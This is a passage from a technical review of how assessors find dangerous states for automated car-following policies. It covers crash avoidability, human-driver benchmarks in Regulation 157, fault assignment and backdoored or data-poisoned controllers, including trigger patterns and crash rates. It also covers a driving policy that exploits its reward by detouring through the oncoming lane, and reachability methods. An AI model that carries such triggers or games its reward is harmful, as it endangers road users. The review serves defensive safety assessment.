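Li and colleagues' condition has a different drawback, because it assumes the policy makes a mistake. This suited their purpose, since their tampered policy does accelerate near the trigger. A sound policy brakes there, but the condition would still label the state dangerous. If the assessor wants to discover how the policy behaves, the target should be contact itself, meaning a gap of zero or less. If the computation needs a larger target, the assessor can use contact within a short time under the acceleration the policy actually commands. Time to collision and required deceleration remain useful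 for ranking near misses in a log.

### Crashes that nobody could have avoided

A search that counts crashes will find many from the unavoidable-collision set, such as when a neighbouring car swerves in and brakes with half a metre to spare. These crashes are uninformative about the policy. *ScenePilot* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores every moment of a simulated encounter on how close the automated car is to failing and on whether a collision is still physically avoidable. It then trains the surrounding traffic to produce encounters that are avoidable in principle but that the policy fails. On the SafeBench test suite, this raised collision rates by 6.2 percentage points while keeping physically impossible encounters rare.

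Ruan and colleagues consider RSS distances too conservative for this purpose, so their physical test starts from RSS but removes the response time. For cars with equally good brakes, the required gap is then the difference between their stopping distances, v_r²/(2b) − v_f²/(2b), where v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars and b is their braking deceleration. With b = 6 m/s², a car travelling at 4.0 m/s behind one travelling at 2.0 m/s needs a gap of 1.0 m. At a gap of 2.4 m, an automated car that brakes fully and at once therefore avoids the collision even if the leader makes an emergency stop. The test also allows for steering, since a car can sometimes swerve round another that it cannot stop behind, but on a single-lane ring it can only brake.

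### The human benchmark in Regulation 157

Regulators judge the car by what a good human driver could avoid, as well as by what is physically avoidable. Under Regulation 157, an active lane-keeping system must not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". As guidance on what is preventable, an annex describes two simulated drivers for three situations: another car cuts in, the car ahead leaves the lane and reveals a slower one, or the car ahead brakes suddenly. If the simulated driver crashes, the situation counts as unpreventable.

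One model reacts to emergencies after a fixed delay. The other, the Fuzzy Safety Model from the Joint Research Centre, can also brake gently in advance.

| Feature | Fixed-delay model | Fuzzy Safety Model |
|---|---|---|
| What starts a reaction to a cut-in | The other car strays over 0.375 m from its lane centre | The paths are due to cross and a danger score exceeds 0 |
| What starts a reaction to a braking leader | Deceleration above 5 m/s² | A danger score exceeds 0 |
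| Time to recognise the risk | 0.4 s | None |
| Delay before braking | 0.75 s | 0.75 s |
| Braking | Full only, 7.6 m/s² | Up to 4 m/s² in advance, up to 6 m/s² in an emergency |
| How fast braking builds up | 0.6 s to full | 12.65 m/s² per second |

In a cut-in, the fixed-delay driver also waits until the time to collision is below 2 seconds. The Fuzzy Safety Model computes two danger scores between 0 and 1. Its proactive score compares the gap with the room needed if the leader brakes at 7 m/s², plus a margin for a 2 m gap at standstill. Its critical score compares the gap with the room needed if the leader holds its speed. In the 2.4 m state, the proactive score is 1, but the critical score is 0 because 2.0 m would be enough for a delayed but comfortable response. The model therefore sets the braking at 4 m/s², which alone avoids contact by about 10 cm if the leader holds its speed.

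For cut-ins, the regulation also has a formula for the automated system itself. If the other car keeps a steady speed lower than the automated car's and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, the system must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision at lane entry exceeds v_rel/(2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s, where v_rel is the closing speed. The formula allows 0.35 seconds to notice the danger and apply the brakes, followed by braking at 6 m/s². At a closing speed of 2 m/s, the threshold is 0.52 seconds, or a gap of 1.03 m.

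These standards draw the line in very different places. Here is the smallest gap at which each would avoid a collision if the automated car starts at 4.0 m/s and the leader holds 2.0 m/s:

| Standard | Smallest gap |
|---|---|
| Physics, braking at 6 m/s² at once | 0.33 m |
| Regulation's formula for the automated system | 1.03 m |
| Fixed-delay driver who has already recognised the risk | 2.25 m |
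| Fuzzy Safety Model, braking no harder than 4 m/s² | 2.30 m |
| Fixed-delay driver who has yet to recognise the risk | 3.05 m |

At a gap of 2.4 m, a fixed-delay driver avoids the crash if they have already recognised the risk, but not if they are only beginning to notice it. The two cars' speeds and the gap between them therefore don't determine whether a human could have prevented a collision. The assessor also has to record how the cars reached that state, or at least how long the danger had been visible.

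If the leader brakes at 7 m/s² instead, both simulated humans crash. In 0.75 seconds the rear car covers 3.0 m, but the gap and the leader's stopping distance add up to only 2.7 m. A computer that responds within 0.1 seconds could still stop. According to the regulation, an automated system may be able to prevent some collisions that a human could not. An assessor looking for weaknesses in a policy should therefore exclude only the states in which a collision is physically unavoidable, and should keep and mark those that are unpreventable only by human standards.

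### How good the simulated humans are

Mattas and colleagues compared the two simulated drivers, the fixed-delay model and the Fuzzy Safety Model, with RSS and the regulation's cut-in formula, varying the speeds, the distance and how quickly the other car moved sideways. The fixed-delay model and the formula gave similar results. RSS and the Fuzzy Safety Model prevented more crashes when the other car moved over slowly from far ahead, because they reacted before the situation became an emergency. In drone recordings of German motorways, real drivers also reacted early, easing off a few seconds before a car crossed the lane marking. The team judged their own Fuzzy Safety Model the most suitable of the four. However, the recordings contain no crashes, so they cannot show at what point a real driver could no longer avoid one.

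Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) ran a harder test in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*. They reconstructed 38 cut-ins from American roads in which a real driver had braked and narrowly avoided a crash, then replaced the driver's braking with each model's response. Without any reaction, 24 of the 38 would have ended in a collision.

The fixed-delay model crashed in three events. In the 34 events where it braked, it braked a median of 0.5 seconds later than the human. The three crashes involved cars that moved sideways quickly, and the model doesn't account for sideways speed or react faster when the danger is more urgent. The Fuzzy Safety Model never crashed, but it braked a median of 0.7 seconds earlier than the human, and in five events more than 2 seconds earlier. In one, it braked for a car two lanes away.

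The sample is small and leaves out drivers who swerved or were distracted. It also leans towards young drivers, who should be easier to outperform, so the three crashes count more heavily against the fixed-delay model. Using a benchmark that reacts late means excusing a policy for crashes that a good driver would have prevented, while using one that reacts too early may mean blaming it for crashes that no human could have prevented. Olleja and colleagues conclude that both models need substantial improvement before being used in a regulation.

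The fixed-delay model has another limitation in car-following. Its reaction delay starts only when the leader brakes harder than 5 m/s², but the hostile leader that Li and colleagues computed slowed at just 0.07 m/s². Taken literally, the model would never respond, and the resulting crash would count as unpreventable even though any attentive driver could avoid it. The Fuzzy Safety Model suits gradual approaches better because it checks the gap at every time step.

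Assessors should report the parameters of whichever model they choose along with the results. Mattas and colleagues set the Fuzzy Safety Model's comfortable braking to 3 m/s², whereas the regulation uses 4 m/s². GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists later proposals to amend the regulation.

### When the neighbour provoked the crash

Preventability is separate from fault, because a reckless driver may cause a situation that the automated car could easily have escaped. RSS assigns responsibility to the car that failed to respond properly once the gap first became unsafe. It also forbids reckless cut-ins, so a rear-end collision is not automatically the rear car's fault.

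Regulation 157 makes a similar allowance. The system must avoid hitting a leader that brakes as hard as it can, unless that leader has just cut in and left less than the minimum following distance, which is about 4.6 m at 4.0 m/s. At that speed, the requirement still applies if the policy itself closed the gap to 2.4 m, but not if another car cut in 2.4 m ahead and braked fully.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Socially Acceptable Perturbations for Efficient Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles*, took fault into account when searching for failures. On a simulated three-lane motorway, they used reinforcement learning to train one hostile car to make a fixed lane-changing policy crash into any nearby vehicle. The hostile car earned 1 point if the policy was at fault and made no attempt to avoid the crash, and 0.5 if the policy was at fault but braked hard or abandoned its lane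 change. It lost 0.5 or 1 point if the other vehicle was at fault, so simply ramming the policy's car would lower its score. The policy had been safe in ordinary simulated traffic but crashed many times once the hostile car was present.

This scheme is weak because it decides fault using only the last time step before impact, one second earlier. If both cars are within their lanes at that point, it blames the rear car. A hostile car that cuts in sharply, straightens up and brakes can therefore shift the blame onto the policy. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge leaving out the part of RSS that goes back to when the danger began, and suggest adding it by giving the hostile car a memory.

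For a security assessment, a provoked crash should count against the policy whenever the policy could have avoided it. RSS and Regulation 157 both support this by requiring a car to avoid any collision it can avoid without causing another, whoever created the danger. Fault is still worth recording, because it shows which kind of attacker a weakness would attract. Someone planning an insurance claim needs the automated car to be at fault, so crashes like those in Zhang and colleagues' search are the ones to fix first. An attacker who only wants a collision does not care about blame, so a search that discards crashes caused by the neighbouring vehicle would miss states this attacker could use.

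## Why the same state can be safe for one policy and dangerous for another

When a collision is physically avoidable, the policy determines whether it happens. In the state that Wang and colleagues tested on the single-lane ring, steady braking at 0.71 m/s² is just enough to avoid contact if the leader holds its speed. A policy that keeps braking harder than that is safe in this state, while one that holds its speed or accelerates hits the leader. The original controller braked about four times as hard as necessary, and the tampered copy accelerated.

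The team repeated the comparison on a two-lane ring with 21 vehicles in each lane, where the automated car also changes lanes to smooth the traffic. In both tests they made the leader drive slowly for one second.

| | Single lane | Two lanes |
|---|---|---|
| Automated car's speed (m/s) | 3.99 | 3.80 |
| Leader's speed (m/s) | 2.23 | 1.81 |
| Gap (m) | 2.17 | 2.08 |
| Braking needed if the leader holds its speed (m/s²) | 0.71 | 0.95 |
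| Original controller | Braked at 2.98 m/s², no crash | Braked at 0.98 m/s², no crash |
| Tampered copy | Accelerated at 0.78 m/s², crashed within about 1 s | Accelerated at 0.09 m/s², crashed within about 1 s |

In the two-lane crash, the acceleration hardly mattered, because at a steady speed the car would have hit the leader only about 0.02 seconds later. The tampered copy crashed because it failed to brake, so an assessor who looks only for sudden acceleration would miss this kind of failure.

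The original two-lane controller also came close to failing. If it had kept braking at 0.98 m/s² behind a leader at constant speed, it would have avoided a collision by 6 cm. It may have braked harder as the gap shrank, but Wang and colleagues give only one braking figure. They claim that their policy endangers the car ahead only if someone has tampered with it. This claim goes further than their evidence, which covers the original controllers in only a handful of states, and the reward used to train those controllers has no penalty for collisions.

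On the single-lane ring, the tampered copy crashed in all 20 runs from random starts, so its true crash rate is above 86% with 95% confidence. But every run used the same attack, so the results don't show how far the dangerous region extends around that state.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the policy was vulnerable because of overfitting, or learning its training data too closely. They retrained it with regularisation, a penalty on large network weights. The untampered retrained policy still braked and avoided the crash, but its tampered copy still crashed, this time from 3.38 m/s with the leader at 2.20 m/s and a gap of 2.78 m. Braking at 0.25 m/s² would have prevented the collision. They report only one penalty strength, so a stronger penalty might have worked better.

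A tampered policy can also disrupt traffic behind the car. In another experiment, a tampered copy braked at 2.1 m/s² while travelling at 3.99 m/s, about 13 m behind a leader travelling at 3.64 m/s. That state would count as safe by every measure in the previous section, and the original controller accelerated gently in it. After the tampered copy braked, stop-and-go waves returned within about 25 seconds and some cars stopped.

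### Why ordinary performance tests miss the difference

In normal driving, the average total rewards of the original single-lane controller and its tampered copy differed by only 0.2%. The averages cover three tests, each with 400 seconds of automated driving.

The scores are close because a total reward depends only on the states that a run visits. Suppose two policies give the same command everywhere except in one small region of speeds and gaps. If they start in the same traffic with the same random seed, their runs are identical until the car enters that region, and so are their scores for fuel use, smoothness and collisions. If each run has a probability p of entering the region, the chance that N independent runs all miss it is (1 − p)^N. If one run in 10,000 enters the region, a test of 1,000 runs has about a 90% chance of missing it.

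A vulnerable region is therefore specific to a policy. On the same ring, in the same 2.17 m state, both an IDM driver and FollowerStopper would brake. A map of dangerous speeds and gaps, such as the one Li and colleagues computed for a tampered controller, applies only to the policy it was made for. Even a retrained version with the same test score needs a new map, so the assessor should record exactly which network weights were tested.

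### Weaknesses that nobody planted

A policy can have such a region even if no one has tampered with it. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes that agents meet only a fraction of rare situations in training, so they can still behave unsafely in such situations. The reward function can also create an unsafe region if it leaves out a danger or rewards the wrong behaviour.

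Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, found examples of both. They trained policies on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia, in simulated traffic where copies of the same policy drove most of the moving vehicles. The policy that was better at completing routes had the equivalent of 57 years of driving experience. They then tested that policy in CARLA, a more realistic driving simulator.

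- **Red lights.** The training reward penalised crossing a red stop line, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction. The policy learned to drive around it through the oncoming lane. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 violations the team inspected. Most of the rest came from a difference in how the two simulators define a violation.
- **Stop signs.** The reward had no penalty for failing to stop. In 14% of 117 recorded violations, the policy drove through and created a dangerous situation. In most of the others there was nobody to give way to.
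- **Tight turns.** The policy sometimes stopped halfway round a turn that it had room to complete. The team suspects that such turns were missing from the training map, but did not test this.

Image recognition models have similar weaknesses. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that models trained on clean data often have natural counterparts to planted triggers. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) call such weaknesses "natural" trojans and warn that attackers may be able to exploit them just like planted ones.

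### Telling a planted trigger from an accident

A crash alone is not enough to tell whether a policy has a planted trigger or a weakness it learned from ordinary training. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that without assumptions about the training data, a planted trigger is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature. For example, adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an image classifier label the whole picture "tennis ball", even though nobody tampered with its training. The paper is about images, but in car-following, engineers can at least use physics to tell when a command is harmful, though not why the policy gives it.

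Automated detectors have had mixed results. Two standard methods that look for unusual patterns inside the network did not separate Wang and colleagues' triggers from genuine data. *BehaviorGuard* (2026) reports that tampered policies show a small but persistent shift in their choice of actions, whatever the trigger. If this also holds for car-following, comparing commands state by state could reveal tampering that doesn't show up in total rewards. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) searches for behaviour by another agent that makes the policy's reward collapse. The search doesn't require knowing the trigger, but it would also flag accidental weaknesses because it counts any sequence that causes a collapse.

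Better evidence comes from the policy's history. Wang and colleagues could attribute the crash to tampering because they had the original controller and ran it in the same situation. An assessor who receives only a finished policy can try to recreate that comparison:

1. Check where the data and weights came from, who could change them, and whether the delivered file matches the developer's own copy.
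2. Train several new policies from verified data with different random seeds. If they all fail in the same region, the cause is probably the reward or the training traffic. If only the delivered policy fails, tampering is more likely, although training runs also differ by chance.
3. Remove suspicious records from the training data and retrain. If the weakness disappears, those records probably caused it, and the assessor can ask whether they describe real driving.
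4. Check whether the reward explains the failure, as it does for the detour around the red stop line.

Retraining is practical for a small car-following network but expensive for a large driving system. Reese and colleagues found that statistical analysis of a model's weights works best when the model is small and a reference set is available. The retrained policies could serve as that set.

A hostile driver can exploit both accidental and planted weaknesses, so both belong in the security-critical region, but they need different repairs. An accidental weakness calls for a better reward, more varied training or a safety filter. If someone planted the weakness, there may be others, and Reese and colleagues describe complete removal as an unsolved problem, so it is safer to discard the policy and train a new one from verified data.

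### Triggers that involve several vehicles

In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025) studied driving agents trained offline, which learn from recorded driving instead of trying actions themselves. A tampered agent turned sharply left or braked suddenly when other vehicles moved in a trigger pattern, such as two cars passing it at the same time, one on each side.

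The table shows how often agents failed to reach their destination safely when the trigger was two cars passing together and the response was a left turn. Each figure comes from 100 simulated drives.

| Route | Untampered agent | Tampered, no trigger | Tampered, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Medium | 23% | 15% | 100% |
| Hard | 18% | 33% | 100% |

Without the trigger, the tampered agent did better than the untampered one on the medium route and worse on the hard one, so its ordinary failure rate does not reliably reveal the tampering. A map based on two speeds and one gap could miss this weakness. To find it, an assessor would have to include cars beside and behind the automated car and vary how they move over several seconds.

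Chen and colleagues tested two defences that are applied during training. Smoothing the recorded trajectories reduced the failure rate for sudden braking from 100% to between 21% and 31%, but the rate for the left turn stayed at 100%. The other defence, which limits the influence of unusual training examples and adds random noise, left the failure rate at 100% in every test.

### Classical controllers tuned on data

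Neural networks are not the only controllers at risk. In work for the 2026 USENIX Security conference, Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues, in *BADControl*, tampered with the data used to tune two classical types of controller. A PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller for cruise control computes acceleration from the error e, the difference between the actual and desired gap:

acceleration = K_p × e + K_i × (accumulated e) + K_d × (rate of change of e)

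An LQR (linear-quadratic regulator) multiplies several measurements, such as gap error and relative speed, by fixed numbers called gains, chosen to minimise an objective function. Engineers often fit the gains to recorded data.

The tampered controllers drive normally until traffic ahead speeds up and slows down in a particular rhythm. They then amplify the oscillation until the car hits the one in front. A sequence of states, rather than any single state, triggers the collision. A PID controller's output also depends on its accumulated error, so the same controller can respond differently to the same speeds and gap depending on what happened before.

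Burbano and colleagues simulated motorway driving at 72 to 104 km/h. When the attacker's acceleration stayed at or below 3 m/s², the tampered PID controller crashed in 33% of runs and the tampered LQR in 78%. Between 3.5 and 5 m/s², both crashed every time. The untampered versions never crashed. In tests with small robot cars, the gentlest manoeuvre caused crashes in half the runs and stronger ones caused crashes in every run. In simulated lane-keeping, the tampered PID controller let 62% of the car's width cross into the next lane and the tampered LQR 43%, compared with 0% for the untampered versions.

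An automated search tool, Acero, found one crash in 30 runs with the tampered PID controller and none in 30 with the LQR. At each step, Acero chooses the manoeuvre that most reduces the time to collision, but this attack works only if the time to collision rises before it falls. Acero's failure to find a crash is therefore weak evidence of safety.

The team's first defence is regularisation, here a penalty applied while tuning the controller. They measured the greatest factor by which each tampered controller amplifies an oscillation at any frequency. Converted from decibels, the results are:

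| Tampered controller | Without regularisation | With regularisation |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, PID | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Cruise control, LQR | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Lane-keeping, PID | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Lane-keeping, LQR | 1.9 | 1.0 |

For PID, the penalty shrinks the gains directly, although a car with gains close to zero would barely respond to the gap. For LQR, the penalty acts on intermediate quantities, so the final controller can still sharply amplify one frequency, as it did in cruise control.

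The other defence, robust optimisation, limits the amplification itself. It finds the LQR gains that perform best on the available data while keeping amplification below a chosen limit γ for every possible alteration of the data up to size ε. This imposes infinitely many conditions, which the matrix S-lemma reduces to one that standard software can handle. In the cruise-control test, this defence removed the dangerous peak and left the controller's response close to that of the untampered version. Burbano and colleagues also report that the attack caused no crashes in several simulations with the defence in place. The guarantee holds only if the tampering is no larger than ε. The method also relies on a linear model of the car and controller, so it does not apply directly to neural-network policies.

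## Computing the region backwards from the collision

Backward reachability finds dangerous states by working back from the target set. It first finds the states that lead into the target within one short step, then the states that lead into those, and so on. Each step reuses the previous result, so doubling the time only doubles the work. If an assessor instead simulated forward from each state, they would have to try every sequence of actions the leader might take. A leader that chooses between full braking and full acceleration ten times a second has 1,024 possible sequences over one second and about a million over two.

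### The value function

The computation needs a function g that is positive outside the target set and zero or negative inside it. If the target is contact, g can be the gap. The value function V(x, τ) is the lowest value of g the leader can cause within time τ, starting from state x. The security-critical region is the set of states where V ≤ 0, and its edge is the zero level set, the surface where V = 0.

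Suppose an automated car at 4.0 m/s is 0.20 m behind a leader at 2.0 m/s, and its policy brakes at 3 m/s². With no time left to run, V is the present gap, 0.20 m. After 0.1 seconds the gap is 0.03 m if the leader accelerates at 3 m/s², and −0.015 m if the leader brakes at 6 m/s². The lower number counts, so V = −0.015 m for τ = 0.1 s and the state joins the region. A solver does this at every point on a grid of states, then repeats it with the new values:

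V(x, τ + Δτ) = min[ g(x), min over u of V(x′, τ) ]

Here u is the leader's acceleration and x′ is the cars' state after Δτ. Ten steps of 0.1 seconds give the region for one second.

As the step shrinks, this rule turns into a Hamilton-Jacobi equation, the partial differential equation that Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, explain in a tutorial:

∂V/∂τ = H(x, ∇V), with V(x, 0) = g(x)

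∇V lists the slope of V in each variable. H, the Hamiltonian, is the rate at which V changes as the cars move. Solving the equation as it stands gives the states from which the cars are in the target at exactly time τ. If the solver also stops V from rising above g, as the step-by-step rule does, it gives the states from which the cars enter the target at some moment up to τ. Bansal and colleagues call the first result a backward reachable set and the second a backward reachable tube. An assessor normally wants the tube, because a collision after 0.6 seconds matters even if the calculation covers a full second.

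The region includes the states on its edge. *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) proves this for any bounded, continuous measure of failure that is zero or negative exactly when the system fails.

### A hostile leader and a fixed policy

For two cars in one lane, the Hamiltonian has three terms:

H = p₁ × (automated car's acceleration) + p₂ × (leader's acceleration) + p₃ × (leader's speed − automated car's speed)

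The factors p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the slopes of V with respect to the automated car's speed, the leader's speed and the gap. In the textbook problem, the automated car chooses its acceleration to maximize H and the leader chooses its own to minimize H, which gives the unavoidable-collision set. To get the security-critical region, the assessor puts the policy's actual command into the first term, which leaves only the leader's choice. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) uses this form to verify fixed controllers, including neural networks.

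The difference is large. The table gives the widest gap at which the automated car hits the leader within one second if it starts at 4.0 m/s and the leader starts at 2.0 m/s.

| Automated car | Leader holds speed | Leader brakes at 3 m/s² | Leader brakes at 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerates at 0.5 m/s² | 2.25 m | 3.58 m | 3.92 m |
| Holds speed | 2.00 m | 3.33 m | 3.67 m |
| Brakes at 3 m/s² | 0.67 m | 1.83 m | 2.17 m |
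| Brakes at 6 m/s² | 0.33 m | 0.67 m | 1.00 m |

If neither car can brake harder than 6 m/s², the bottom right cell marks the edge of the unavoidable-collision set. A state with a 2.4 m gap is well outside that set, but any policy that holds its speed or accelerates there would hit a leader that brakes hard. A policy that brakes at 3 m/s² avoids a collision, even if the calculation runs for longer than a second, but only by 7 cm.

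The arithmetic is easy for these four policies because each gives the same command in every state. A learned policy's command changes with the state, and a leader may do best by changing its behaviour partway through. A backward computation can find such sequences of behaviour, including ones like the rhythm that triggered Burbano and colleagues' tampered controllers, because V already includes the best continuation from every state. The computation works only if the state contains everything the policy responds to, which for a PID controller includes the accumulated error.

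The leader's acceleration appears in only one term, where it is multiplied by p₂. The minimum therefore always lies at one end of the leader's allowed range, so the solver has to test only two values. The minimum is at the hardest braking if p₂ is positive and at the hardest acceleration if p₂ is negative.

### Why grids stop at about five variables

Lin and colleagues solved an aircraft-taxiing problem with three variables on a grid with 101 points on each axis. This took a graphics processor at most 2 seconds. The table scales that time up in proportion to the number of grid points.

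| Variables | Grid points | Memory, at 4 bytes per point | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.03 million | 4 MB | 2 seconds |
| 4 | 104 million | 416 MB | 3.4 minutes |
| 5 | 10.5 billion | 42 GB | 5.7 hours |
| 6 | 1.06 trillion | 4.2 TB | 24 days |
| 10 | 1.1 × 10²⁰ | 440 exabytes | 6.8 million years |

A coarser grid takes less computation but locates the edge of the region less precisely. With 101 points covering gaps from 0 to 20 m, the spacing is already 0.2 m, a fifth of the smallest safe gap in the calculation above. The number of variables can also grow quickly. A second neighbouring car adds two, its speed and its distance. Lichtlé and colleagues' policy responds to its own car's speed over the past half second, which would add about five more at ten samples a second.

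### A linear surrogate in ten coordinates

Li and colleagues applied backward reachability to a tampered policy on the 230 m ring. Their state has only three variables, the two speeds and the gap, which is few enough to compute on a grid. They saw the policy as the obstacle, because a neural network gives no formula for the automated car's acceleration and they could not write down the Hamiltonian without one. They therefore replaced the two cars and the policy with a surrogate model, fitted to simulation data and linear in a larger set of coordinates than the original three.

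Adding coordinates can make a nonlinear system linear. Suppose x shrinks by 10% at each step and y becomes 0.5y + x². The rule for y is nonlinear because of the square. If we add a third coordinate z = x², which shrinks by 19% at each step, then y becomes 0.5y + z and all three rules are linear. The Koopman operator generalises this by describing any system linearly through functions of its state, although this usually takes infinitely many functions. A practical Koopman surrogate uses only a few, which introduces some error.

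Li and colleagues use ten coordinates, which are the cubic monomials in the two speeds and the gap, such as v_AV³, v_AV² × gap and v_AV × v_leader × gap. The cube roots of v_AV³, v_leader³ and gap³ recover the original speeds and gap. Their published collision condition is h ≤ 0.5, where h = v_leader + gap − v_AV, with speeds in metres per second and the gap in metres. Because the power is odd, cubing preserves this target set: h ≤ 0.5 exactly when h³ ≤ 0.125. Expanding h³ gives a weighted sum of the ten coordinates, so the target has a flat boundary in the ten-dimensional space. The published condition leaves out the ½ in the distance term ½at², so the target includes some states that are slightly short of a collision. For example, if v_AV is 4.0 m/s, v_leader is 2.0 m/s and the gap is 2.4 m, then h is 0.4 and the state is in the target, but a car accelerating at 0.5 m/s² would still be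 15 cm short of the leader after one second.

They then fit the model to simulated traffic sampled every 0.1 seconds:

ψ(next) ≈ A ψ(now) + B u

Here ψ is the list of ten coordinates and u is the leader's acceleration. Least squares chooses the 100 entries of the matrix A and the 10 entries of the vector B to minimise the squared prediction error over all samples. A and B give the state one step ahead, but the Hamilton-Jacobi equation uses the state's rate of change, so they have to be converted first. For a 0.1-second step, A becomes (A − I)/0.1 and B becomes B/0.1, where I is the identity matrix.

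A fitted matrix can have eigenvalues above 1. An eigenvalue is the factor by which the matrix stretches a particular direction at each step, so an eigenvalue above 1 makes even a small error grow exponentially. Li and colleagues therefore look for the closest matrix whose eigenvalues stay below a limit γ < 1. They tested this on a separate three-variable linear system, in ten runs with 500 training and 500 test samples each. The stabilised matrix predicted one step ahead about as well as the least-squares matrix, but its errors grew far less over many steps.

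They computed the regions with a level set toolbox, standard software for Hamilton-Jacobi equations. A full grid in ten variables would be too large to compute, and they say only that a linear system is easy to decouple. This problem doesn't need a grid, because the model and the edge of the target are both linear. V therefore stays linear too, and the solver only has to update one vector w of ten weights as it steps backwards in time. At each step it adds the lowest possible value of (w·B)u to a running total, then multiplies w by the transpose of A. A state belongs to the region if w·ψ plus the total is at most 0.125. An assessor can use this short calculation to check a region produced by a larger program.

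### What the 99% result measures

Li and colleagues computed regions for 0.5, 1, 5 and 10 seconds. The solution also gives a leader input for each. Assessors can use this input as a worst case when judging monitors and safety margins, but it is not useful as a manoeuvre to try on a road.

Each of 1,000 runs in SUMO started from a random state inside the regions and used the computed input with the real controller. Over 99% of the runs reached the target set. In a half-second example, the automated car entered the set at about 4 m/s, about 2.2 m behind a leader travelling at about 2 m/s, and hit the leader about a second later.

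With 1,000 runs, the true success rate is very likely above 98%, so the computed regions contain few false alarms. The test can't detect missed states, because every run started inside a region. If the real region filled 10,000 grid cells and the computed one covered only 4,000 of them, nearly every run would still succeed, and the operator would assume the other 6,000 cells were safe. An assessor also has to start runs outside the region, especially just beyond its edge.

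Li and colleagues also don't compare these results with a leader that holds its speed. The computed ten-second input brakes at 0.07 m/s² and then stops braking, so it slows the leader by less than 0.7 m/s. Many of those starts might have reached the target without any hostile driving. The half-second example has a similar problem, because its two cars must have started much closer together than the paper's description implies. The paper describes the starting traffic as evenly spaced, which on this ring means gaps of about 6 m. Shrinking such a gap to 2.2 m in half a second would take an average closing speed of over 7 m/s.

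The leader's gentle braking, at 0.07 m/s², raises another doubt. In a linear model the worst input lies at one end of the leader's acceleration range, so either that range was very narrow or Li and colleagues chose the input by some other rule. They do not state the leader's acceleration limits. If the range was narrow, the region for a leader that can brake at 6 m/s² is larger than the published one, possibly much larger.

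Reaching the target set also differs from crashing, because the target set is defined on the assumption that the automated car accelerates. An intact policy would brake, so the published method would show only where a leader can bring the two cars close together, and many of those states are harmless.

### Where the surrogate and its error bound go wrong

The surrogate misrepresents the leader's influence. If the leader's speed is v and its acceleration is u, the coordinate v³ changes at a rate of 3v²u. The same braking therefore has four times the effect on this coordinate at 4 m/s as at 2 m/s, but a constant B gives it the same effect at every speed. A model that also multiplies u by the coordinates would avoid the problem, although its value function would no longer be linear.

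Stabilising the matrix introduces another distortion. The model has no constant term, so if every eigenvalue is below 1 and the leader holds its speed, all ten coordinates shrink towards zero. In real traffic, one car can follow another at 3.8 m/s indefinitely, but even at the slowest decay that γ = 0.997 allows, the model's predicted speed falls to about 3.4 m/s after ten seconds. After one second it has fallen by only 1%, so regions computed over shorter times are less distorted.

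Li and colleagues do not report how many traffic samples they used or how the leader drove in them, so it is also unclear how well the data covered the dangerous states. Samples from settled traffic would contain little information about how the policy behaves at half the normal gap.

To support the long regions, they offer a bound on the accumulated error. If every one-step error is at most ε, the model has N coordinates and no eigenvalue exceeds γ, then after k steps the error should be at most

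εN(1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ), which never exceeds εN/(1 − γ)

The paper gives no γ for the traffic model, so the multiples here use 0.997, the largest eigenvalue in the separate three-variable test. With that value and N = 10, the limit is about 3,300 times the one-step error. For the four published horizons, the multiples are roughly 50, 99, 465 and 865.

These multiples apply to cubes of speeds and distances. For a leader at 2.0 m/s, the speed cubed is 8, and a one-step error of 0.01 in that cube is equivalent to a speed error of less than 1 mm/s. After one second, the bound places the leader's speed between 1.9 and 2.1 m/s, which is still useful. After ten seconds, it allows anything from a standstill to about 2.6 m/s. The computed region can stay within a bound this loose and still have a badly misplaced edge.

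The proof also mistakenly sets the norm of Aⁱ, a measure of that matrix's size, equal to the sum of the i-th powers of A's eigenvalues. This is false for general matrices. For example, if A has 0.9 in both diagonal positions, 5 in the top right and 0 in the bottom left, both eigenvalues are 0.9, so the formula limits the total error to 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 times the one-step error. But if each step adds an error of 1 to the second coordinate, the error in the first coordinate approaches 5/(1 − 0.9)² = 500.

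The bound holds for symmetric matrices with no negative eigenvalues, but least squares rarely produces such a matrix. The proof also requires real eigenvalues, whereas the true matrix in the paper's three-variable test has a complex pair. The total error still stays finite if every eigenvalue has a magnitude below 1 and the one-step errors are bounded. However, the factor in front of ε can be far larger than N/(1 − γ), and the assessor has to calculate it from the fitted matrix.

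*Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (Xu, Serry and colleagues, 2025) handles linearisation more rigorously. It linearises a known model around a planned path, uses the model's second derivatives to bound the worst error over a box of nearby states, and adds that error to the disturbances that the sets must withstand, so the sets are guaranteed for the known model. The method needs equations that can be differentiated twice, so it could not start from recorded traffic alone.

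### Solving with the real policy

The surrogate is unnecessary for a policy that responds only to the two speeds and the gap. A grid solver needs only the policy's command at each grid point, not a formula for the policy. An assessor can compute these commands by running the network about a million times, which takes seconds for a small car-following network.

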